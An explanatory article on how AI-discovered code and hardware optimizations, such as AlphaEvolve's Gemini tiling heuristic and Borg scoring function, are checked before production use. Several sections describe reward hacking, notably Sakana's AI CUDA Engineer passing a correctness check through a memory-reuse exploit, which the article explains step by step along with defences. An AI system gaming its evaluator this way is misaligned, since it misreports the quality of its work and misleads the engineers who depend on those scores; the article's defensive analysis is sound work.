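# How AI-discovered optimizations are verified before use in production AI systems

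## AI-discovered optimizations and the checks they face

An AI-discovered optimization is a change to code, hardware or a model's design that an automated search found and that is meant to make a system faster, cheaper or more accurate. Some of these changes now run in production AI systems, which organisations use for real work rather than experiments. Others helped to build those systems. A mistake in such a change can affect many models, since a fault in a heavily used matrix routine affects every model trained with it. Each change therefore has to pass a series of checks before adoption, some automatic and some human.

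Four cases are especially well known. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, according to the paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaDev, an earlier system from the same company, found shorter routines for sorting a handful of numbers, which were added to the C++ library of LLVM, a widely used compiler project. AlphaChip, also from Google, arranges the blocks of a chip, and Google has used its layouts in its own AI chips. Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically searches for neural network structures, and companies have used some of the resulting designs in products.

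### The search loop

The searches differ in detail, but they all propose a candidate, score it, and use the score to decide what to propose next. One example is AlphaEvolve, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests on 67 mathematical problems. Its generator, a large language model, writes modified versions of some of the better programs found so far. Its evaluator, ordinary deterministic code usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores it. The generator then works from the higher-scoring programs in the next round.

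*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, defines the evaluator as a function *h* that maps a candidate to one or more numbers, which the search maximises. If the goal is a large graph with some property, *h* runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. If the goal is a faster program, *h* can return the negative of its running time. The user marks which blocks of code the system may change, and the rest stays fixed. One evaluation may take seconds or about 100 hours of computing, so users can set up a cascade that runs quick tests on every candidate and slower tests only on the promising ones.

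Language models often write plausible code that is wrong. Novikov and colleagues argue that running and scoring each program protects AlphaEvolve from those mistakes, but it does so only when the mistakes lower the program's score. If a wrong program scores well, AlphaEvolve uses it to generate new programs.

Evaluator errors matter more for a search than for a human programmer. Let *q* be a candidate's true quality and *e* the evaluator's error, so that the score is *s* = *q* + *e*. Picking the highest *s* out of thousands of candidates favours a high *e* as well as a high *q*. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one program in a thousand. An engineer who writes three versions by hand will probably never run into the flaw. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that a search for the payments company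 Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. At the hypothetical error rate, and treating candidates as independent, about six bad programs would get through a search of that size, and the chance of none getting through would be roughly 0.25%. Real candidates are not independent, and this makes the problem worse because the generator produces variations on a bad program once it has scored well. Bad programs may also score better than good ones, because skipping part of the work saves time.

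This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for models that settle, during training, on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A search that doesn't train a model can also find such solutions. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in their mathematical work and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the evaluator used a discrete approximation to test conditions that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, so a function could pass if it was positive at every test point but negative in between.

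The best-known case in kernel writing is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for Nvidia chips. In February 2025, the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard versions. A Twitter user then examined some of the published programs and found that a number of them had bypassed the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana attributed this to "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" in a statement quoted by the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

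Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several defences to AlphaEvolve users. These include rejecting code that calls certain system functions, confirming that nothing outside the marked blocks has changed, running each candidate twice on the same input to see whether the output repeats, and keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model never receives. It also recommends treating any candidate that finishes within microseconds as suspect, since it has probably hard-coded the answer. These defences all target known tricks, so catching a flaw that nobody has thought of requires some other kind of check.

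### Kernels, compilers and rounding

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic that neural networks need in bulk, mostly matrix multiplication. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google has its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes as basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory. A kernel is a low-level program that runs one operation on such a chip. A compiler translates the code people write into the chip's instructions and rearranges it to run faster.

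Much of a kernel's speed depends on tiling, which means splitting a large matrix operation into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory. If a multiplication produces a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, tiles of 128 by 128 divide the work into 64 pieces, one for each of 64 cores. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this is too few to keep a GPU busy. One remedy is to split the calculation of each number in the table. Each number is a long sum of products, so two cores can each add up half the products and then combine their totals. This is mathematically equivalent, but rounding on the chip can change the answer.

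Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, a little over seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent lie 8 apart. In that format:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the upper line, the computer can't represent 100,000,001 exactly, so it rounds the number to 100,000,000 and loses the 1. In the lower line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1, so the 1 remains. Both lines contain the same three numbers, and the hardware is working correctly in both.

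Adding numbers in a different order usually changes the result only slightly. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all zero or very close to it. A kernel normally adds in a fixed order, so the same multiplication repeated a thousand times on a GPU gave identical results. But a new kernel that adds in a different order may give results that differ from the old kernel's in the last digits, starting with its first run.

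This makes correctness hard to define for kernels. The usual test compares a candidate's outputs with those of a reference implementation, a trusted and often slower version, and accepts differences up to some tolerance. A tolerance of zero rejects good kernels over rounding differences, but a generous one lets through small errors that have nothing to do with rounding.

### What a check can establish

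A check can help answer one or more of three questions: whether the changed system still computes the right thing, whether it is better in real use, and whether the change alters anything that nobody measured.

Comparing a change's output with a reference helps establish whether it computes the right thing, as does a mathematical proof where one is feasible. Neither helps much in judging whether the change is worth having. If an operation accounts for 5% of a model's training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast saves 2.5%, and the saving may be smaller if the new kernel slows down whatever runs next to it. Measuring the real saving requires timing the whole job against the existing version, on the hardware that will run it.

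Effects that nobody measured are harder to deal with, because tests cover only what someone thought to check. A new kernel might need more memory, fail on an unusual matrix size, or be too tangled for engineers to repair a year later. Broad checks help most here: running the kernel in a complete model, having people read its code, and releasing it to a few machines before the rest.

The importance of each question depends on the type of change. Kernels, sorting routines and chip layouts should leave results as they were, so there is an old answer to compare with. A sorting routine must return exactly the right order, while a kernel must agree with its reference within a tolerance. A new chip layout moves blocks and wires, which changes signal timing, area and power use but not the circuit's logic.

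A new network architecture or optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) has no single correct output to check against, because it changes what the model computes, and a different output may well be better. Engineers have to rely on statistical evidence instead. They train the new version and score it on a held-out set of test cases, which were kept out of the search, to see whether the gain generalises. A new kernel can also change the model slightly, since tiny rounding differences can add up over a long training run.

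### One kernel from search to production

A team might set up a search for a matrix-multiplication kernel for a language model that is faster than the one it already trusts. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends three tiers of tests for the evaluator in such a search: whether a candidate runs safely, whether it is correct, and how well it performs.

The first check rejects candidates that don't compile, and a scan of the source code rejects those that call forbidden functions. The evaluator then tests correctness by running the candidate and the old kernel on the same random matrices and comparing the outputs. This test can miss bugs that appear only at certain matrix sizes. For example, a candidate that handles numbers in groups of 128 and ignores any left over would pass on matrices 1,024 or 2,048 wide, because both widths are multiples of 128. The test would catch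 the error if it included a matrix 1,000 wide.

Google's guidance differs on how to score programs that fail some correctness tests. *Evaluator implementation patterns* favours partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8 and the search can build on programs that are nearly correct. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends making correctness a hard gate, with a failing score for any incorrect program however fast it is, and calls this the primary defence against gaming. Partial credit probably helps a search get started, but a hard gate must still apply at some point before adoption so that a fast program that fails one test in five cannot be selected.

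Candidates that pass are then timed on the same type of chip that the model uses, after a few warm-up runs and with repeated measurements to reduce noise. *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026) describes a similar set of checks for business software: build validation, unit tests, performance checks, automatic analysis of the source code, and review by a language model. On one large Java codebase, the system sped up seven heavily used functions by an average of about 15 times. Google Cloud warns against using a language model's raw rating as the live score because it is slow, noisy and easy to game. CodeEvolve uses the model's review in addition to the tests.

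So far, no person has reviewed any candidate. According to Google Cloud's guidance, AlphaEvolve cannot search on a goal that requires a person to judge each solution. People apply their judgement before the search, when they design the evaluator, or after it.

When the imagined search ends, the team tests the winning kernel again on held-out matrices with new sizes and values. This test is the most likely to catch the kernel that ignores leftovers, provided the new sizes really are different. The team then trains the full model with the winner for a while and monitors both speed and model error. Engineers read the code and decide whether they will maintain it. Finally, the team deploys the kernel to a small share of the machines, with the old one kept available as a fallback, and then to the rest. Real projects skip or merge some of these steps. A team short of time can easily stop after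 the timing result, since speed is what it set out to improve.

### Who does the checking

Until July 2026, checking AI-discovered optimizations was mostly a matter for the companies that built the searches. On July 9, Google opened AlphaEvolve, which had been in private preview since December 2025, to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). A customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The service sends back modified programs, and the customer's machines run them, score them, and send the scores to the service.

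Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* states that customers are responsible for designing and building the evaluator. Under the company's other guidance, they are also responsible for its security. This arrangement lets customers keep test data private and run tests on the relevant hardware. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, compiled, ran and validated candidate kernels directly on its Frontier supercomputer, using its own rules for numerical accuracy. When Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to change a TPU circuit, the proposal had to pass the verification Google already requires for its chips. Cloud customers receive the generator and some written advice, but must provide that kind of verification themselves.

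Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe adoption in four steps: define the problem, measure, optimize, and apply the result in production. None of these steps separately checks the winning solution, though the technical documentation recommends such a check. In the same announcement, Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains, an early customer, describes a more cautious arrangement: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* warns that the search will exploit any property the evaluator leaves out, for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a human likewise still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

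Most accounts of production use come from the developer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had become a core part of the company's infrastructure, but the evidence is the company's own. InfoQ noted that every performance figure in the July launch came from Google or from customer testimonials on Google's blog, with no independent benchmarks. This limits what anyone else can confirm, though it is no reason to think the figures are false, and Google has a strong interest in not training Gemini with a broken kernel. Outsiders found Sakana's mistake because they could examine its kernels, and anyone can read and run AlphaDev's sorting routines in LLVM, but outsiders have no comparable way to repeat a Gemini training run with the old tiling and the new.

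## Limiting the search to changes that preserve the computation

Some searches don't need to test each candidate for correctness, because engineers let them vary only choices that cannot change the specified result. This is usually called correctness by construction. Suppose a program is meant to compute *f*(*x*) from an input *x*, and its output is *K*(*x*, *t*), where *t* is a setting that affects how it does the work. If *K*(*x*, *t*) = *f*(*x*) for every input and every setting in an allowed set *T*, a search can try any rule *h* that picks a setting from *T* for each input. The output will still equal *f*(*x*), though a bad rule can make the program slow.

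Engineers then have to establish the equality only once, for the program and its settings, instead of testing thousands of candidates separately. Candidates also can't save time by skipping part of the work, which removes the main reward for cheating, so the evaluator only has to measure speed. Both points hold only if the equality covers every setting in *T*, the rule returns nothing outside *T*, and the rule has no other effect on the program.

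Two AlphaEvolve deployments at Google rely on this approach. One chooses tile sizes for a kernel used in training Gemini, and the other ranks machines for the software that assigns work in Google's data centers.

### Tile sizes for a Gemini kernel

The kernel multiplies matrix *A* by matrix *B* to produce matrix *C*. It cuts *A* into *M*-by-*N* tiles and *B* into *N*-by-*P* tiles, and each matching pair contributes to an *M*-by-*P* tile of *C*. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the heuristic (a rule written as code) that chooses *M*, *N* and *P* based on the shapes of *A* and *B*.

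Each number in *C* is a sum of products:

*C*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *A*ᵢₖ*B*ₖⱼ

Tile sizes determine when the chip fetches each number and which products it computes together, but every product still enters the sum exactly once. If the sum has 1,024 products, *N* = 128 splits it into eight partial sums and *N* = 256 splits it into four, but the total is the same in exact arithmetic. Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel as correct by construction because AlphaEvolve changes the tiling strategy but not the mathematical operation.

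Good tile sizes are hard to choose. Larger tiles let the chip reuse more of the numbers it has already fetched, but they use more of its fast memory. With two bytes for each input number and four for each number in the running total, one set of tiles occupies 2*MN* + 2*NP* + 4*MP* bytes, which is 2 MiB if every side is 512 and 8 MiB if every side is 1,024. The best choice also depends on the shapes that suit the chip's matrix unit, the memory that neighbouring operations need, any operations fused into the kernel, and details of the compiler. Engineers have traditionally either written a rule by hand, which requires deep knowledge of the hardware, or run an autotuner, which must search for good sizes again whenever the input shapes change.

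AlphaEvolve's evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs for a variety of shapes, so its score reflected the effects of memory traffic and compiler quirks without anyone having to model them. The team collected the shapes automatically from people who used the kernel. They used half of the shapes in the search and kept the other half to test whether the winning heuristic worked on other shapes.

The split matters because a heuristic can contain any code. A candidate could list the best tile sizes for every shape in the search half and use a poor default for everything else. It would do very well during the search but badly on the evaluation half. However, both halves came from the same pool of users, so the split can't show how well the heuristic would suit a later model with differently shaped layers.

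Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the existing expert-designed heuristic. Gemini's overall training time fell by just 1% because the kernel accounts for only part of the work. They don't give separate results for the two halves, which would have shown how much of the gain carried over to new shapes. They also report that engineering time fell from several months to days in the white paper, but from weeks to days in their announcement the same week.

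### Ranking machines in Borg

Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheduler that first finds machines that meet a job's constraints and have enough available resources, then scores those machines to pick one. AlphaEvolve changed a function used in the scoring step, so a poor score can send a job to an inconvenient machine but not to one that failed the first step. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". As a further safeguard, Borg's master process rejects assignments based on out-of-date information, and the scheduler then has to reconsider them.

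The heuristic is meant to reduce stranded resources. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processors are idle. Let *c* be the CPU the job needs divided by the CPU free on a machine, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. The published formula is:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

If a job needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, then for a machine with 4 CPUs and 8 GB free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. For a machine with 2.5 CPUs and 16 GB free, *c* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.25, so the score is −(0.8 + 0.25 + 0.3125 + 3.2), or about −4.56. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. That machine then has 2 CPUs and 4 GB left, enough for another job of the same kind. The second machine would have been left with half a CPU and 12 GB of memory, much of which might have gone unused.

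The two ratios penalise this kind of imbalance. Their sum, *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*, never falls below 2, and it reaches 2 only when the job takes equal shares of the free CPU and memory. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of room:

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 2 CPUs, 4 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
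| 2.5 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 |

On its own, then, the formula would choose the emptiest machine in the table over one with a gap that the job fits exactly. Verma and colleagues explain that spreading jobs out leaves room for spikes in demand but breaks up the free space that large jobs need, while tight packing hurts jobs whose users have underestimated the resources they need. Borg also takes other objectives into account when it chooses a machine, so the formula doesn't determine the choice alone.

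An early version of AlphaEvolve found the formula, starting from the heuristic then in production. It scored candidates in a simulator of Google's data centers that used historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. The team then tested the best candidate on unseen recent workloads, where it outperformed the production heuristic, and rolled it out to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and that the new heuristic recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025, it had been running for more than a year.

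Google preferred this code to a policy produced by deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to make the decisions. Novikov and colleagues report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, although they give no figures for the comparison. The function is only a few lines long, so an engineer can work out its preferences by hand, as in the table above. With a neural network, the engineer would have to run many cases and could not be sure that they were representative.

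Readability is not a strict requirement for Borg, though. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a different AI model that engineers compiled directly into the scheduler. The model went through the same testing and rollout as any other change to the scheduler's code. A new scoring function would presumably go through the same process, but Novikov and colleagues don't describe it.

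### How far the guarantee reaches

For the Gemini kernel, *K*(*x*, *t*) equals *f*(*x*) exactly only if the arithmetic is done without rounding. Changing *N* can change the order in which the chip adds the products, and floating-point rounding can then change the last digits of the result. This is probably harmless, since any tiling heuristic that responds to matrix shape varies the order of additions to some extent, including the one that AlphaEvolve's version replaced. But it weakens the guarantee from identical results to results that are about as accurate as the old ones. Novikov and colleagues don't discuss rounding when they describe the tiling work.

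Tiles that are too large for the chip's memory cause a more obvious failure. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026), which describes a later Google system that writes TPU kernels, counts a failure to allocate fast memory as a failure to compile. *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, also requires a kernel to obey the TPU's rules on block shapes before its output is compared with a reference. A tiling candidate that chose oversized tiles for one of the search shapes would most likely have crashed before it could be timed. The same crash could happen later on a shape that nobody had collected, and it would stop a training job with an error, which would be expensive but easy to notice.

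Wrong numbers are much harder to notice. A new tile size changes the program the compiler translates, so it might trigger a compiler bug that no earlier size did. The kernel itself could also mishandle numbers left over at the edge of a matrix, and that mistake could stay hidden until a heuristic chose a tile size that didn't divide the matrix evenly.

AlphaEvolve would not have introduced either bug, but a search is likely to trigger them because it tries combinations that engineers never used. If the evaluator measures only time, a faulty combination would pass, and it would even score higher than a correct one if it ran faster. Calling the tiling search correct by construction therefore assumes that the kernel and the compiler work at every tile size the heuristic might return. Novikov and colleagues mention memory capacity and "low-level compiler intricacies" as reasons why a good heuristic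 is hard to write, not as ways the result could be wrong.

MaxKernel's main loop relies on a similar assumption. It tests a kernel against a reference before tuning the tile sizes, so the final kernel may have different tile sizes from the one that passed the test. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also compared the generated kernels' outputs with a reference, using a tolerance of 0.01 for most tasks and up to 0.1 for some.

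The heuristic's code should return three numbers, but in principle it could also alter something that the rest of the program uses. Google Cloud recommends checks for forbidden calls and for edits outside the marked blocks, which make this less likely. A stricter design would run the heuristic separately and accept only three whole numbers from an approved list. Novikov and colleagues don't specify how they enforced the boundary between the heuristic and the rest of the program.

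Borg's guarantee is firmer because the scheduler checks each machine before the heuristic scores it, but the check covers only whether the machine can run the job. Verma and colleagues list other factors that the scoring step has to weigh, such as how many lower-priority tasks Borg would have to kill to make room and whether a job's tasks are spread across different power supplies. A ranking that left these out could always choose a machine that can run the job and still make outages worse. Borg's other scoring objectives, which are outside the function that AlphaEvolve rewrote, presumably prevent this.

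The formula also divides by zero when a job requests no CPU, because it computes *m*/*c* and *c* is then zero. The published version is in Python, where ordinary division by zero stops the program with an error. Google wrote Borg in C++, where the same floating-point calculation normally gives infinity. Every machine with some free CPU would then score minus infinity, so the scores could not be used to rank them. The scheduler might pick one arbitrarily. If its code accepted only scores above minus infinity, it would pick none and the job would wait indefinitely, even though many machines could run it.

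Reiss, Tumanov and colleagues analysed a month of records from a Google cluster of about 12,000 machines in *Heterogeneity and Dynamicity of Clouds at Scale*, and found that a large number of jobs requested zero CPU. They supposed that these jobs needed so little that they could run on whatever was left over. To get around the same arithmetic problem, the researchers rounded the zeros up to the next largest request before calculating ratios of CPU to memory.

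Very small requests, which were also common, are not a problem. Verma and colleagues found that 20% of non-production tasks asked for less than a tenth of a CPU core. A job that needs 0.01 CPUs and 4 GB would score about −200.5 on the machine with 4 CPUs and 8 GB free, and about −62.8 on the one with 2.5 CPUs and 16 GB, so it would go to the machine with more memory to spare. This preference disappears only when the request is exactly zero.

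Novikov and colleagues don't address the zero case. The function has been in production for more than a year, which suggests that Google handles this case somewhere, perhaps by rounding requests up before they reach the function. The simulator might also have exposed the problem if the snapshots included such jobs and the simulator ran the real scheduling code. Verma and colleagues describe a Google simulator that contains a complete copy of the production code for Borg's master, but it is unclear whether AlphaEvolve used the same one.

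### What Google has disclosed

The largest omission is that Novikov and colleagues report no comparison of the Gemini kernel's outputs under the old and new tilings, and no trial training run before adoption. The same white paper does describe checking outputs on random inputs for a search that rewrote an attention kernel's code. The researchers may have thought such a check unnecessary for tiling, or run one without reporting it. Comparing the two tilings on a few thousand matrices would take very little compute beside a Gemini training run, so it would be surprising if nobody at Google had done it. Still, outsiders have only the argument that a tiling change preserves the computation by construction, which doesn't rule out a compiler bug.

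In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the infrastructure results impressive but wrote that he couldn't evaluate them in depth because "not enough information is given", and that he lacked the expertise to judge them reliably anyway. Google's May 2025 announcement gives the same headline figures, and a May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues lists newer uses, but neither explains how the tiling or Borg heuristics were checked. If Google had followed Google Cloud's advice to make correctness a strict requirement, the tiling search would probably have compared outputs as well as measuring speed.

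*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same basic design, used AlphaEvolve to write heuristics for the LLVM compiler. One of them controls inlining, in which the compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. The compiler checks that each replacement is legal before the heuristic decides whether to make it. The researchers conclude that the compiler's output is correct for any heuristic that integrates successfully. This is slightly too strong because, as with tiling, different inlining decisions send different code to the later stages of the compiler, which may trigger an existing bug there.

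Chen and colleagues first tried to make programs smaller. They tested their best heuristic on versions of the target application from four consecutive months, where it reduced size by 5.75% to 5.95%. Across more than ten other production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network Google was already using. These tests cover changes over time and differences between applications. The tiling work split its shapes in half, apparently at random, which could not test either.

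Attempts to make programs faster went less well. One search started from a rule that never inlined anything and levelled off after 60 rounds. Every inlining decision made by the resulting heuristic was legal, but programs compiled with it ran about 2.4% slower than those compiled with LLVM's own.

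## Comparing outputs with a trusted reference

A search that rewrites a kernel's arithmetic doesn't guarantee a correct result, so engineers usually run each candidate alongside a reference implementation and compare the outputs. This check works for almost any kernel and takes few resources. But its reliability depends on a few choices that people make before the search begins, and poor choices have let badly broken kernels pass.

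### How the comparison works

The evaluator draws random inputs, such as two matrices filled from a normal distribution, and runs the reference and the candidate on them. It then compares the outputs number by number. If the reference gives *y* and the candidate gives *x*, the usual rule accepts *x* when:

|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*y*|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every number, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors on larger numbers. A candidate fails if even one number is outside the limit. KernelBench, a widely used Stanford benchmark, applies this rule to 250 kernel-writing tasks, using operations from the neural network library PyTorch as the reference. It sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, as Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) explain in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually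 Reach?* For 32-bit numbers, a candidate may be off by 0.0051 if the correct answer is 50, but by only 0.0001 if it is 0.

The rule needs a relative tolerance because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The absolute tolerance covers sums in which large terms cancel and leave a result near zero. A correct kernel's rounding error can then be a large fraction of the result, and a relative tolerance alone would reject the kernel.

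The 16-bit tolerance is looser because 16-bit formats are less precise. Bfloat16, a format common in AI training, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Two correct kernels can easily produce neighbouring values. If the reference runs in the same format, it rounds too, so part of the measured difference is the reference's error. Running the reference in 64-bit arithmetic removes most of that error.

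### AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code

AlphaEvolve's work on attention used this kind of test. Attention is the central operation of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and FlashAttention is a popular, fast way to compute it. Google's compiler translates the FlashAttention kernel and the code around it into a series of intermediate forms, each closer to the chip's instructions. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit those forms directly for one configuration of a transformer that serves users at scale on GPUs.

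The evaluator compared each edited version with the unmodified code on randomised inputs. When the search ended, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs ran 15% faster.

The experts' review matters more than the random tests here, since no test could cover every input to an attention kernel. The experts must have reasoned from the code, but Novikov and colleagues don't describe how. They also don't define "correct" for a kernel that may round differently from the original, or give the tolerance or the number of test inputs. The search targeted a single configuration, which usually has fixed shapes, so there was less need to vary them in testing. Anyone who reused the code for a different model would have to test it again.

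Novikov and colleagues say the tiling heuristic and the Borg function went into production. They don't say this about the FlashAttention code, so it may have remained a demonstration.

### Choosing the inputs and shapes

Passing a test shows only that the outputs matched on the inputs tried, and ordinary random numbers leave out many cases. Softmax, an operation used in attention, turns a row of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. Because *e*⁸⁹ is too large for the 32-bit format, a careful kernel first subtracts the row's largest number from every entry, which doesn't change the answer. A search could save time by dropping the subtraction. Tests that draw inputs from a standard normal distribution would almost never reveal the problem, since those inputs are very rarely above 6.

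The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* update added an option to draw inputs from several other distributions. One of them, the log-normal, produces a number above 89 about once in 300,000 draws, so a test matrix with millions of entries would almost certainly expose the missing subtraction. The tasks still use normal inputs unless users turn the option on.

The shape of the input also matters. Many kernels process a row in fixed-size blocks and fill the unused places in the last block with padding. In a softmax, the padding should be minus infinity, because *e* to that power is 0 and adds nothing to the total. Suppose a kernel with blocks of four numbers pads with 0 instead. For a row of three zeros, each output should be 1/3, but the padding adds *e*⁰ = 1 to the total, so the kernel returns 1/4. The kernel is still correct on a row of four numbers, which needs no padding.

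*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a softmax kernel with this bug. The kernel passed all 10 tests on regular sizes but failed 6 of 10 on sizes chosen to be awkward. KernelBench uses five random inputs per task, all of the same shape, so it could miss the bug every time.

Number formats and memory layouts cause similar problems. The 16-bit format float16 cannot hold a number above 65,504, so squaring 300 in it gives infinity, while the same calculation works in 32 bits. A kernel written for a matrix stored row by row may also read the wrong entries if another part of the program has transposed the matrix. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines shapes, formats, layouts and the operation's own settings into a grid of test cases, and a kernel has to pass every one. It also adjusts the tolerances for each of six hardware platforms.

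A carelessly written test can also reject correct kernels. A neural network layer usually starts with random weights, so the test must give the reference and candidate the same ones. Agarwal and colleagues once forgot to reset the random number generator between the two, and three correct convolution kernels appeared to be wrong by 140%. They found four of the ten measurement mistakes they made during the project by running a hand-written kernel they knew to be correct through the whole process. This precaution takes little effort for any team building an evaluator.

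### Planted bugs

Sarkar's wider aim was to find out how much a fixed-shape test misses. The corpus contained 24 small kernels, some for GPUs and some stand-ins that run on a CPU. Fifteen were correct, and the other nine contained the kinds of bugs language models are known to make, such as a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it.

Sarkar then tested the kernels by fuzzing, or running them on many varied, automatically generated inputs. Sarkar ran each kernel on 30 cases in each of two number formats, for about 1,440 cases in all. The input sizes came from lists that deliberately included awkward values such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. Sarkar compared each output with a 64-bit reference result rounded to the format under test, using a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and format. The random number generator started from a recorded seed so that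 anyone could replay a failure exactly.

The test caught all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one correct and one faulty attention kernel and repeated the experiment on five types of GPU. On each, the test caught all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones. So the results don't depend on one chip, but the repeat added only one new bug.

This is good evidence that varied shapes and an accurate reference can catch these particular mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about kernels in general, because Sarkar wrote both the bugs and the test. Even if the nine bugs were a random sample of real ones, catching all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%. The corpus also can't show how often language models write such bugs, since Sarkar decided how many to include and acknowledges this limit in the paper.

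The claim that a fixed-shape test passes all nine is harder to assess, though it is plausible for some of them. One kernel should divide each row by the square root of its mean square, but divides by the mean square itself. With standard normal inputs, both values are close to 1 for a long row, so the mistake barely changes the output. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the outputs would be about 1.7 times too large.

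Another bug doubles the output of GELU, a function that many networks apply to each number between layers. For an input of 1, the kernel returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84. KernelBench's looser tolerance allows an error of about 0.018 there, so KernelBench would reject the kernel. Sarkar lists the kernel as passing a fixed-shape check but doesn't give that check's tolerance. Unless the inputs were very small, the tolerance must have been far looser than KernelBench's.

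### The AI CUDA Engineer and its successor

The best-known failure involved Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which searched for faster kernels on KernelBench's 250 tasks. Outsiders challenged its speedups in February 2025. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe an archive of about 30,600 kernels, of which some 17,500 had passed the correctness test. They acknowledge that a memory exploit let the system avoid the test in a small percentage of cases.

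Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common trick of this kind. The evaluator runs the reference, which writes the right answer into the GPU's memory. When the evaluator releases that memory, the answer stays there until something overwrites it. The candidate kernel then allocates memory for its own output, gets the same region, and leaves it unchanged. The evaluator finds the right answer there, so it passes a kernel that finished in almost no time because it computed nothing.

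Sakana's exploit was probably similar. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* mentions that, before the launch, the company threw out early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Sakana then announced its speedups with another exploit still in place. Filling the output memory with invalid values before each candidate runs would prevent this kind of reuse. So would running the candidate before the reference, provided no answer remains from an earlier test.

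The archive is still useful, but researchers have to check its kernels themselves. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers took Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel, reviewed it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

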